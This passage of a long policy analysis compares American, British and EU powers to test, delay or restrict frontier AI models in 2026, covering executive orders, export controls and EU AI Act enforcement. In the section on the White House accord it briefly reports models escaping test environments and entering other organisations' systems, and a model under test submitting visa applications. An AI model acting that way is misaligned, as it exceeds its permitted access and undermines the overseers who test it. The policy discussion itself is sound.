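| Homeland Security, through its cyber defence agency CISA | Shares the lead; advises the NSA on the threshold; helps hospitals, small banks and utilities get defensive tools |
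| Commerce, through NIST | Advises on the benchmark and framework; not among the bodies listed to advise the NSA on the threshold |
| White House offices, including the national cyber director | Advise on the benchmark and framework; the cyber director and the science adviser also advise on the threshold |

The order does not mention CAISI, which had tested models for two years and which NIST had just presented as the industry's main contact. CAISI has a role only through its parent agency. Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported complaints from some officials that a new group was getting work CAISI already did.

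Under the last part of section 3, nothing in the section "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new AI models. Sacks, who praised the signed order, said that it "expressly forbids" new licensing, as quoted in NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026). The wording is weaker than that, because it stops officials from using section 3 as their authority for licensing but not from relying on another law. Under section 5, the order also creates no rights enforceable against the government in court, so a company under pressure from officials could not sue on the basis of the licensing clause alone.

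The order also sets no consequences if the tests go badly. It gives the government no power to demand a fix or delay a launch, and the developer still decides when to release the model, as WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* points out.

### A test of hacking only

The benchmark measures only hacking ability. A model that was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the programme even if it could guide a beginner through making a biological virus, or tended to deceive its operators or evade their control. Biden's order had covered both of these other dangers. The Congressional Research Service sees the new order as part of a wider shift from the safety of AI systems themselves to security against attack.

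The gap may be smaller in practice, because a model that passes a hacking threshold will often be strong in other fields too. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking skill to its general ability to understand and modify complex software. But section 3 doesn't instruct the agencies to look at those other fields, and the NSA would be an odd choice to do so. Uren noted in May that the intelligence agencies know a great deal about hacking but that biological and chemical weapons are "not exactly" the NSA's expertise.

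CAISI can still test for biological and chemical risks under its own agreements. A developer may therefore deal with one set of officials about hacking and another about everything else. deBlanc-Knowles, Bansal and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reading between the lines of Trump’s new executive order on AI*, a collection of first reactions from the Atlantic Council, that companies may not know which agency to work with on each issue.

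A related memorandum that Trump signed on 5 June does mention control. In it, he tells the national security agencies to make sure that the AI systems they adopt are reliable and "controllable", but he puts no condition on what companies release.

### The case for a head start

The order's design applies the argument for early warning to hacking. A model that can find a flaw in a hospital's software helps whoever uses it first. Ferren and Nguyen describe the order as an attempt to create a "window of opportunity". The government learns early that a dangerous model is coming, trusted partners use it to find flaws, and the Treasury's clearinghouse coordinates the repairs. The worst flaws should be fixed by the time criminals have the model or one like it.

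Supporters also like that the order creates a routine. Anthropic had to invent its own release process for Mythos, and deBlanc-Knowles thinks a standard one would spare the next company that work. Nguyen argues that companies and security officials need each other's knowledge, because companies see dangers everywhere but lack the national security experience to judge which are serious, while officials often can't tell a new threat from a familiar one. Because participation is voluntary, the government could start within weeks, without waiting for Congress.

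Finding flaws is often easier than fixing them. Ferren points out that many school districts and water plants struggle to install even the repairs that already exist. The German Marshall Fund's *A Tap on the Brakes?* reports that CISA, which is supposed to help them, has shrunk from 3,400 staff to 2,200. The order's expanded hiring scheme would reportedly bring in 800 specialists, fewer than CISA alone has lost. The order provides no new money and relies on existing budgets.

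Thirty days may also be too short. Raul Brens Jr., in the Atlantic Council collection, notes that Washington took about two months to issue an order in response to Mythos, and asks whether slower institutions can do anything useful in half that time.

The shorter period limits testers less than it might seem, though. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, whom Frazier and Rozenshtein cite, counted six model releases in a recent three-month span. If all six qualified and releases were evenly spaced, testers would have about six models at a time with a 90-day review and about two with a 30-day review. The same staff could therefore spend as many working days on each model in either case. The cut mostly removes waiting time, which matters more for repairing flaws than for testing.

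Any American review can protect defenders for only a limited time. Ferren cites research showing that people can reproduce some of Mythos's methods with open-weight models. Some attackers won't need such a model, because buying a stolen password is cheaper. The order probably gives defenders a modest amount of extra time before attackers have the most capable new tools, which helps only if someone uses it to install fixes.

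### Too weak without a law?

Many of the first critics wanted a stronger order. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, welcomed the order but said he "would go farther" and make reviews mandatory, as did two advocacy groups quoted in Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). DeBlanc-Knowles can easily imagine a developer rushing a model to market instead of waiting for a federal process. The companies most likely to do this are also the ones whose models the government would most need to see.

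CSIS doubted that the order would change much, even for companies that take part, because the five leading developers had already agreed to testing by CAISI. It called the order an expansion of existing practice to more agencies. That seems right about agencies' access to models, but the order also added a shared threshold and a joint process for choosing the first users.

The benchmark's secrecy is another weakness. Steven Tiell of the Atlantic Council objects that hospitals, utilities and Congress will have to act on assessments they cannot check. Secrecy keeps the questions out of training data and stops attackers from using the benchmark as a list of useful techniques, but it also prevents outsiders from telling whether the NSA has set the threshold so high that almost no model qualifies.

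The NSA also has its own interests here, because it attacks foreign networks as well as defending American ones. Another Atlantic Council contributor, Jen Roberts, expects that early knowledge of what models can do will shape the agency's offensive plans. The NSA may sometimes prefer to leave a flaw unrepaired so that it can exploit it. The order directs officials to coordinate repairs but does not specify how they should settle such a conflict.

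The usual reply to calls for a law is that companies have good reasons to cooperate without one. Ferren expects American developers to take part, if only to head off stricter rules. Levi and colleagues add that a company that declines might find it harder to win government contracts or get early access to other developers' models. These incentives make wide participation likely, at least while stricter rules remain a credible threat, but they don't explain why the order had to be so mild. Biden had based his reporting requirement on an existing law, so Trump could at least have tried to require something similar without new legislation.

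### Too much power for the president?

The incentives that make a voluntary programme work also worry critics on the other side. In May, before the White House had settled on a design, Loesel (2026) argued in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* that government vetting would be a source of political leverage. He expected officials' demands to grow, from requiring a company to show that its model will not help to build cyberweapons to requiring it, some years later, to explain why the model disagrees with federal policy. As a warning, he pointed to China, where a registration requirement for AI services became a licensing system in which the state decides what models may say.

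The White House denied any such plan. On the day of the signing, it posted that it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models" and called that level of control government overreach, as Fortune (2026) reported. The order's text partly supports the denial. Officials testing a model's hacking ability have no obvious reason to ask about its political opinions, and a company that dislikes the questions can leave. As an alternative, Loesel preferred that companies voluntarily show new models to CAISI a few weeks before release. The signed order is similar, but it gives the leading role to the NSA, which works in secret.

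The choice of trusted partners is harder to defend. A bank that gets a model like Mythos early can repair its systems before its competitors can, and officials will use a classified test to help decide which bank that is. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who support the order's approach, concede that this gives officials "a lever to pick winners and losers", which Wiles had said the administration did not do. The order also does not address the consequences of refusing to take part, and Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) warns that agencies could use that omission to create their own incentives. WilmerHale expects that some of the voluntary terms may later appear in government contracts.

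Frazier and Rozenshtein answer that the government will have this leverage with or without a programme. Without settled rules, officials would still seek access to dangerous models, but privately and on terms that changed from case to case. After a serious attack, a frightened White House might impose something much harsher. They therefore see a written process, even a weak one, as some protection for companies.

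The clause in section 3 offered limited protection. Within two weeks of the signing, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used a separate power, which the clause did not block, to impose export controls on Anthropic. Axios described this as "effectively creating a licensing regime".

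## Has the American programme been voluntary and open in practice?

The Commerce Department imposed its export controls on 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed the order and three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos but meant for general use. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, reports in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the controls applied to Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5, and that the public lost access to the models. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, attributes the decision to "security fears". It is unclear exactly what officials feared or which legal provision they relied on.

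Export controls restrict what a company may send abroad, but they can also cause Americans to lose a product, because American export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export. A company with millions of users cannot easily check their citizenship, so Anthropic may have had no practical way to keep serving only Americans. In November the company released a successor, Fable 5.2, for general use, so the controls did not shut it out of the market for good.

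### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June, but only to a small group of partners. In its announcement, quoted by the Center for American Progress, the company said it had shown officials its plans and the models' capabilities beforehand and was starting with a limited preview "at their request". It had also told the government which partners were taking part. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad release.

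The twelve-day delay was well under the 30 days that the order allows for government access alone, but it came before any company could have formally joined the programme, because the agencies were still writing the framework. OpenAI nevertheless consulted officials, gave the model to trusted partners and waited before releasing it widely, much as the order describes. Under the order, a company that has completed the earlier stages releases its model when it chooses, whereas OpenAI apparently waited for officials to agree.

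### The unpublished framework

The agencies had until Saturday 1 August to finish the framework. On Monday, a White House official confirmed that it was final but gave no details of its contents, CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House planned to discuss the framework with industry partners the next day.

The administration had not published the framework by 13 October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, pointed out that outsiders did not know which models it covered, who had access to the text, or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress analysis, so the two pieces are not independent. Several senators had also written to the administration with questions.

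There are good reasons to keep some parts of the programme secret, such as the benchmark and the measures that protect a company's model from theft. But most of a framework like this should be procedural. It has to settle how a company applies, how long each stage lasts and how officials choose the partners who get a model early. An attacker would learn little from these procedures, but a small developer needs to know whether its next model might qualify, and a hospital needs to know how to become a trusted partner. Large companies that attend White House meetings are much more likely to find out.

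The Center for American Progress worries most about favouritism. In one of its hypothetical cases, the administration names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but excludes the Democratic National Committee. In another, the president holds back one company's model but allows the release of a model from a competitor in which his family has invested. Published rules wouldn't make such favouritism impossible, but competitors and journalists could check decisions against them.

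### CAISI loses its public voice

The government's older testing programme also became less open. CAISI had never published most of its results, but by late June officials had reportedly told it to stop publishing evaluations altogether. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked it to resume publishing in his letter of 30 June. CAISI released two reports in July, so the letter may have had some effect.

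If so, the effect did not last. On 8 November, an Associated Press story carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Its director, Chris Fall, had resigned. The centre had also been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), presumably because Trump had told agencies in September to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official documents. Many people still call it CAISI.

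Both July reports were about Chinese models, but CAISI used American models for comparison, so readers also learned how well Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 could build attacks on a web browser. Without such reports, the public has to rely mainly on the companies' own safety documents and on what Britain's institute publishes.

The Associated Press story was mainly about CAISI's independence. Officials had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office, according to the version PBS News published as *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). One innocent explanation is that the White House should know what the testers found before it asks companies to delay a launch, and reports sent through NIST and the Commerce Department may arrive too late when a release is days away.

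But CAISI sits inside a measurement agency partly so that its results don't depend on who is in office. Informal reporting leaves few records, and a White House office that has promised a company a quick release, or is in a dispute with one, has a stake in the test results. This is a problem even if the article is wrong about any actual interference, because developers and foreign governments will find CAISI's results less convincing if they suspect that political staff saw them first.

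### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

In the autumn the administration added a second programme, which relies on the companies and private auditors instead of government testers. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that it asks each company to set up:

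1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, during training and after release. They cover hacking, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems in ways nobody intended.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone else and makes sure that the company acts on them.

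The accord covers much more than the June order, whose benchmark measures only hacking. It includes biological and chemical risks, and its clause on unintended break-ins addresses one form of what Biden's order called evasion of human control. That clause followed admissions by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had escaped test environments and, in Anthropic's four cases, entered other organisations' systems. The accord therefore restores coverage of risks that the June order left out, but the companies and their auditors will do the checking.

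The accord's signatories also differ from the five developers that had agreed to testing by CAISI in May. Meta and Nvidia signed the accord but were not among the five, and Microsoft, which was, has not signed.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories went further than Trump did at the time, agreeing that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

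Five days later, on 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force, on his social media platform. Its task is "coordinating the effort of the Federal Government" to keep America ahead in AI and protect Americans' interests, according to ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and Susie Wiles, according to The American Bazaar's *Trump creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to coordinate US AI strategy* (2026).

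Nobody from the Commerce Department is among the four leaders, although the department houses CAISI and imposed the export controls. In May, security officials wanted a rival testing centre under the director of national intelligence. They do not seem to have got it, but the director now leads the whole federal effort.

The day after the announcement, The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) noted that Trump had not explained what powers the group would have. The group adopted a charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, starting a 120-day period to work out how the government should handle AI. Counted from that day, the period ends on 12 February 2027. The group also commissioned a report from the president's council of science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and control of and accountability for models. Gold (2026)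 first reported these decisions in *White House's AI task force gets to work*.

By then the SI Force had taken what it called its first "action", in response to an incident in which an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the group told AI companies to report such incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". This sounds like an order, which is hard to reconcile with self-policing, but it is unclear what the SI Force could do to a company that ignored it.

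On 3 December the SI Force met the six companies and set dates for the accord's commitments. By 31 December 2026 each company has to form its internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards in place. The deadline for the board committee is the least firm. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying the companies "will aim to" have the committee meet by the end of January.

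Four weeks is very little time to choose an auditor for a frontier AI company and agree on what the auditor may see. A company could easily meet the deadline by signing a contract with a narrow scope. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. They will mainly check whether a company's controls work rather than test how dangerous its models are. Good controls matter, but a government that wants early warning of a new hacking ability still needs someone to test the model.

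The SI Force has therefore not replaced the June programme. It has given the White House a regular forum, with set dates, for putting pressure on companies, and its leaders have powers in their own agencies that the group may lack. For example, Ferguson's agency, the FTC, can act against companies that deceive consumers, and has often done so when they broke public promises about privacy. A company that promised an outside audit and then skipped it might face a similar case, although the accord is not legally binding.

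The new programme is also more open in one respect than the old one, whose framework outsiders cannot read. Trump published the accord, and the White House posted the December deadlines online, so anyone can check in January whether a company says it has hired an auditor.

### Is it licensing in all but name?

The critics' case begins with the events of June and July. The Center for American Progress accepts that "no single step creates a licensing regime" but argues that the steps together amount to one. Commerce took Anthropic's models off the market. Two weeks later OpenAI, presumably aware of this, agreed to limit its own launch and then waited for approval. On this view, the export controls work as an implicit threat to every later developer, so officials seldom have to use them again. A company in OpenAI's position can formally refuse a request, but it knows that export controls might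 follow.

The Foundation for American Innovation reached much the same conclusion in an essay published the day GPT-5.6 launched, calling the result "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". The essay's author had predicted this outcome when Trump signed the order. The essay's main complaint is that nobody knows what a company must do to get a licence, and that the administration itself does not seem to know which safety standards would make it comfortable with the broad release of a model as capable as Mythos.

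Both think tanks object to a government power with no written limits, but they agree on less than it seems. The Center does not object to the government's stopping a dangerous model. It concedes that the action against Anthropic "may have been legitimate" and that another administration might have done something similar. It wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict models, with disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.

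The June order doesn't compel companies to share information about their latest models, as Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) noted on the day of the signing, and it expressly disclaims any authority for licensing. Companies also have their own reasons to cooperate. A developer that gives banks and software makers early access to a powerful hacking model reduces the chance that its product causes a disaster, and it builds goodwill with a very large customer. OpenAI had reportedly supported the May draft, which allowed for a longer review, so it may have found its own twelve-day delay annoying but acceptable.

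The timing also weakens one version of the critics' argument. Officials can't have been punishing Anthropic for refusing to join the framework, because it did not yet exist in June. They may have been alarmed by Fable or continuing the government's older quarrel with Anthropic. Either explanation would make the export controls more a reaction to one company than part of a system.

But the critics accept that participation is voluntary on paper. Their claim is about what happens to a company that refuses, and neither the disclaimer nor the lack of a legal duty settles that. It helps to compare what happened with the ordinary features of a licensing system, such as the one for medicines.

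| Feature of a licensing system | American practice in June and July 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| A developer must apply before release | No legal duty; OpenAI showed officials its plans in advance |
| The authority publishes its criteria | No published criteria |
| The authority can block a product | Commerce ended public access to Fable 5 after its launch; officials asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 |
| Selling without approval brings a penalty | None in the order, but officials had just shown what export controls could do |
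| A rejected applicant can appeal | No appeal under the order |

The administration decided when the public got a product, which is the central power of a licensing authority, but it had almost none of the features that make licensing predictable for companies and fair between them. "Discretionary approval" may be a better description. That could be worse for a developer than licensing, because a licence applicant at least knows what it has to prove.

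How much of this continued after July is harder to judge. The best test would be whether a developer that turned down a request suffered for it. In December, Shakeel Hashim still thought that a Senate bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's "current approach" (main item in Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). He is a close observer, but his judgement is not evidence of further cases. The critics are probably right about the early summer, when the two leading developers each lost control of a launch within two weeks. Whether the framework has since made this routine depends on a text that the critics cannot see.

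### What the president can compel

Several existing laws give the executive branch real power over AI companies.

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is probably the strongest legal authority. It lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends sensitive technology abroad or shares it with foreign nationals. The department can impose this requirement through a public rule or by writing to a single company about a particular product. It wrote to Nvidia in April 2025, requiring a licence for sales of the H20 chip to China. Such a letter can take effect at once, without public comment, which makes it well suited to stopping a model days after launch.

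The act covers only exports, so the government could not openly use it to stop a company from serving American citizens. The department's regulations also generally exclude published software, which makes an open-weight model hard to control once anyone can download it. It is also unclear whether answering a foreigner's questions through a website counts as an export, because the user receives text while the model stays on the company's computers. In guidance going back to 2009, the department treated remote access to computing power as a service, not an export. A company fighting controls on a chatbot would probably make this argument first.

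The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president block transactions that involve foreign interests after declaring a national emergency. Courts have enforced its limits. In 2020 a federal judge stopped Trump's first administration from banning downloads of TikTok, partly because the act exempts the exchange of information and personal communications. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the act did not authorise Trump's tariffs. A chatbot also delivers information, so an order that used the act to take one off the market would face an objection similar to the one in the TikTok case.

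The Defense Production Act, the basis for the reporting duty Biden imposed, lets the president demand information from industry, which could include safety test results, and require companies to put government contracts ahead of private ones. It gives no obvious power to forbid a release, and Congress has to renew most of it periodically.

The government can also put pressure on companies as a customer, by refusing to buy from them or by writing testing conditions into contracts. The Pentagon went further when it labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, a decision the administration has been defending in federal court, according to the Center for American Progress. This pressure works best on companies that want government business, and it does not directly prevent anyone from releasing a model to the public.

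None of these laws sets up a general system for approving AI models. The president can stop some releases, mostly because a product used by foreigners counts as an export or because a company wants a government contract. These powers favour action against one company at a time, which is also the kind most open to abuse.

### Where courts might step in

A company that wanted to resist could first argue that the government had exceeded its legal authority. The classic precedent is the Supreme Court's 1952 decision that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War without authorization from Congress. A court could stop officials on this ground if they used the export law to control sales inside the United States, or imposed a licensing requirement that no statute authorized.

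Export controls, however, are unusually hard to challenge in court. Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 act from the ordinary procedure for court review of agency actions. A company can still argue that the department violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded its powers, but the second claim is hard to win. In 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington heard such a claim from a Chinese textile company on an export blacklist and refused to suspend the listing. Judges also tend to defer to the government on national security, particularly when the evidence is classified.

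The constitutional argument would probably rest on free speech. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that export licensing for encryption code was an unlawful restraint on speech, but the full court withdrew the decision to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before the case was resolved. Nobody knows how far this reasoning extends to AI. A model's weights are billions of numbers that no human wrote, and a judge might treat a model that can break into a power grid as a tool rather than speech. The argument would be much stronger if officials made a model's release depend on the political views expressed in its output.

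Coercion through informal requests would be difficult to prove. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that officials may not use threats against private companies to suppress speech they dislike. A developer might rely on this ruling if an official hinted at export controls while asking for a delay, but it would have to show that a threat, and not its own judgement, caused the decision. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, decided the same year, the court rejected a challenge to officials' pressure on social media companies, partly because the companies had their own reasons for removing posts. The incentives that supporters cite to show that testing is voluntary could weaken a developer's case in the same way.

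Courts also have very little to review when the government only makes a request. When an agency denies a licence, the applicant can challenge a formal decision, usually one with reasons. OpenAI had no such decision to challenge in June, because it had agreed to a request. Suing would have taken far longer than the twelve days it waited, and would have damaged its relations with officials who might soon review its next model. The voluntary form therefore protects the government as well as the companies, and courts are unlikely to set the programme's limits until a developer refuses a request and the government tries to force it to comply.

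## What can Britain request and the European Union require?

Britain has a large testing institute with no power to make a company hand over a model. The European Union has that power, backed by fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, but its testing team is much smaller. Neither requires a company to get approval before it releases a model.

### Britain's institute and its agreements

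The AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It reports funding of £66 million a year and a technical staff of more than 100. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, so a worrying test result can reach the top of government quickly. Her two roles also tie the institute closely to the politicians who must act on its findings. That seems less troubling than CAISI's informal reporting to the White House, because Leung holds both posts openly.

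Besides hacking, weapons and loss of control, AISI studies how AI systems influence people. In May 2026 it published a report on whether AI systems will become harder to oversee. In June it published a benchmark of how models respond when users try to find out whether they are dealing with an AI, covering text and speech in five languages. AISI publishes much more than CAISI does, although no law requires it to report its findings.

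Access to models is also voluntary. In *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, the AI Security Institute calls its work with Anthropic and OpenAI "voluntary collaborations". The British government signed memoranda of understanding with both companies in 2025, but neither is legally binding. Microsoft's agreement of May 2026 covers joint work to test its frontier models and assess their safeguards, according to Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*.

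Cooperation gives testers some help that is hard to compel. A willing developer can supply a version of its model with fewer safeguards, explain odd results and fix a weakness within days. But a developer can also refuse or delay. Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the leading companies had not yet given AISI early access to their models, although they had backed such testing at Bletchley five months before. The government could only keep asking for access. Access has improved a lot since then, but AISI still has no legal remedy if a company changes its mind.

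### The law that Labour promised

In its 2024 election manifesto, Labour promised binding regulation for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The King's Speech that July, which set out the new government's plans for legislation, repeated the aim but did not include a bill. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the planned law would make the companies' voluntary testing commitments binding and turn the institute into a body at arm's length from ministers.

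British newspapers reported in early 2025 that ministers were delaying the bill to align with the Trump administration. By June, Kyle wanted a broader bill that would also cover copyright, to be introduced in a later session of Parliament. Adding copyright probably made the bill harder to pass, because a dispute between AI companies and artists over copyright had just delayed another government bill for months. Liz Kendall replaced Kyle in September, and the government had still not introduced the frontier bill by the end of 2025.

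The parties' stated positions on frontier AI mostly date from the 2024 election or earlier. They are closer than one might expect, except on timing:

- Labour promised binding rules for the few companies at the frontier.
- The Conservatives, while in government in early 2024, accepted that every country would eventually need legislation but thought it too early to write any.
- The Liberal Democrats wanted a single regulatory framework for AI across all sectors, which is broader than Labour's plan and less focused on frontier models.
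- Reform UK had no proposals for frontier models in its election programme.

Support for a law also crosses party lines. In December 2025 more than 100 members of both houses of Parliament, including former Labour and Conservative ministers, backed a campaign for binding rules on the most powerful systems. The main obstacle seems to have been the government's wish to attract American investment and avoid a quarrel with Washington. A law that only made existing commitments binding would change little for companies that already cooperate, but it would also bind any that did not.

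### Which models the European rules cover

The EU's rules are in the AI Act, a 2024 law that also regulates many uses of AI. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those "with systemic risk", meaning roughly frontier models that could cause large-scale harm. A model is presumed to belong in this category if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order.

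Computing power is easy to measure before anyone has tested a model, but it is a rough guide to danger, so the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of its abilities or reach. DeepSeek's V3 model of December 2024 was among the best open-weight models of its day, yet its training took only a third of the threshold. Training takes about six operations for each parameter and each token of training text. V3 used 37 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³), or 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

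Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. Developers plan their training runs in advance, so the notice should often arrive before the model is finished. A developer can argue in its notice that the label should not apply to the model. The rules apply to any company that offers its model in the EU, and a company based outside the EU must appoint a representative there.

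### What the developer has to do and report

The developer does most of the testing. Article 55 requires it to evaluate the model with up-to-date methods and to carry out and document red-teaming. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, release or use, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model from theft.

These duties are broad, so the Commission had independent experts write a more detailed Code of Practice. The Code appeared in July 2025, and its safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Signatories agree to examine four dangers in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation of people. The American order of June 2026 is much narrower, with tests only for hacking. Signatories also agree to bring in independent outside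 evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or the company searches but finds nobody qualified.

The Code gives the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, a regular supply of documents.

| What a signatory sends | When |
| --- | --- |
| Its safety framework, which explains how it will judge and limit risks | Within five working days of adopting it, which for a new framework must happen at least two weeks before release |
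| A model report, with the test results and the reasons for considering the risks acceptable | By the day of release |
| An updated model report | When the earlier reasoning no longer holds, and at least every six months for its most capable models |
| A first report of a serious incident | Within 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious security breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm |

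A company can send the AI Office its full model report up to 15 working days after release if it sends a shorter interim report by release day and the Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The Office may therefore first see the full safety case when millions of people are already using the model. The Office does not have to reply before release, and its silence does not mean it agrees.

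By August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the whole Code, while xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the rules stifle innovation, according to CADE's *EU rules on general-purpose AI models now in effect*. Meta also objected that the Code went beyond the Act. No large Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories.

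A developer that refuses to sign the Code must still meet its legal duties under Article 55, and must show the Commission that it does so by other adequate means. The Commission has warned that such companies may get more requests for information, since it will know less about how they work. Signing also has a benefit when the Commission sets a fine, because it must take commitments under the Code into account.

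### What the Commission can demand

If the documents raise doubts, the Commission can investigate further, in stages. Article 91 in the European Commission's edition of the Act lets it demand a developer's safety documents and any other information it needs to judge whether the developer is complying. The request must state its purpose and a deadline. The AI Office may choose to talk to the developer first.

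Article 92 lets the AI Office test a model itself, after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. It can do so to judge compliance when the developer's information is not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel that advises it. The Commission may use outside experts for the tests.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted two weeks before enforcement began, specifies that the European Commission may ask for a model's weights, its source code and the same access the company's own employees have. The Commission can also tell the company to switch off any logging that would record what the testers do, which would stop the developer from learning the test questions and training its next model on them. In principle, European testers can demand closer access than CAISI had to American models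 in its July comparison.

Under the same regulation, the Commission must consider any contracts an outside expert has had with an AI developer over at least the previous 12 months. This is a sensible safeguard, but many of the best private evaluators earn their living from such contracts, so the Commission may struggle to recruit experts who are both skilled and clearly independent.

Once the Commission has gathered evidence, Article 93 allows it to ask a developer to comply with certain duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A recall cannot remove copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. The Commission can demand measures against a systemic risk only if its own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". If the developer offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the matter.

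Article 93 uses the word "request", but the Commission can fine a company that ignores one. It can also fine a company for breaking the rules, giving misleading information or withholding access to a model. Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit for any company with a turnover above €500 million. The Act's better-known maximum of 7% applies to banned uses of AI. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

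Before imposing a fine, the Commission has to send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. A case could easily take far longer than a model stays at the frontier, so the July regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping the model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the company appears to have broken the Act.

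In an emergency, the Commission could block a model before launch, but unlike a licensing authority it would need some evidence that the company had broken the law. A company might also challenge the emergency power, because the Act authorises the Commission to write detailed rules for evaluations and fines, and it is debatable whether this includes the power to ban a product.

### What the AI Office has done since August

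The developers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, the package of amendments that took effect a few days earlier, did not change this date. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains. The Commission's edition of the Act marks every passage the package changed, and Articles 91, 92, 93 and 101 have no such marks.

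A shortage of staff may limit the European Union more than the law does. The EU unit that evaluates models had 36 people just before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the Swiss think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. AISI, which has no enforcement duties, has almost three times as many technical staff as the EU unit has staff in total.

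The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions about Article 55 for developers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) reported that more than 30 developers received requests, some about safety and others about copyright.

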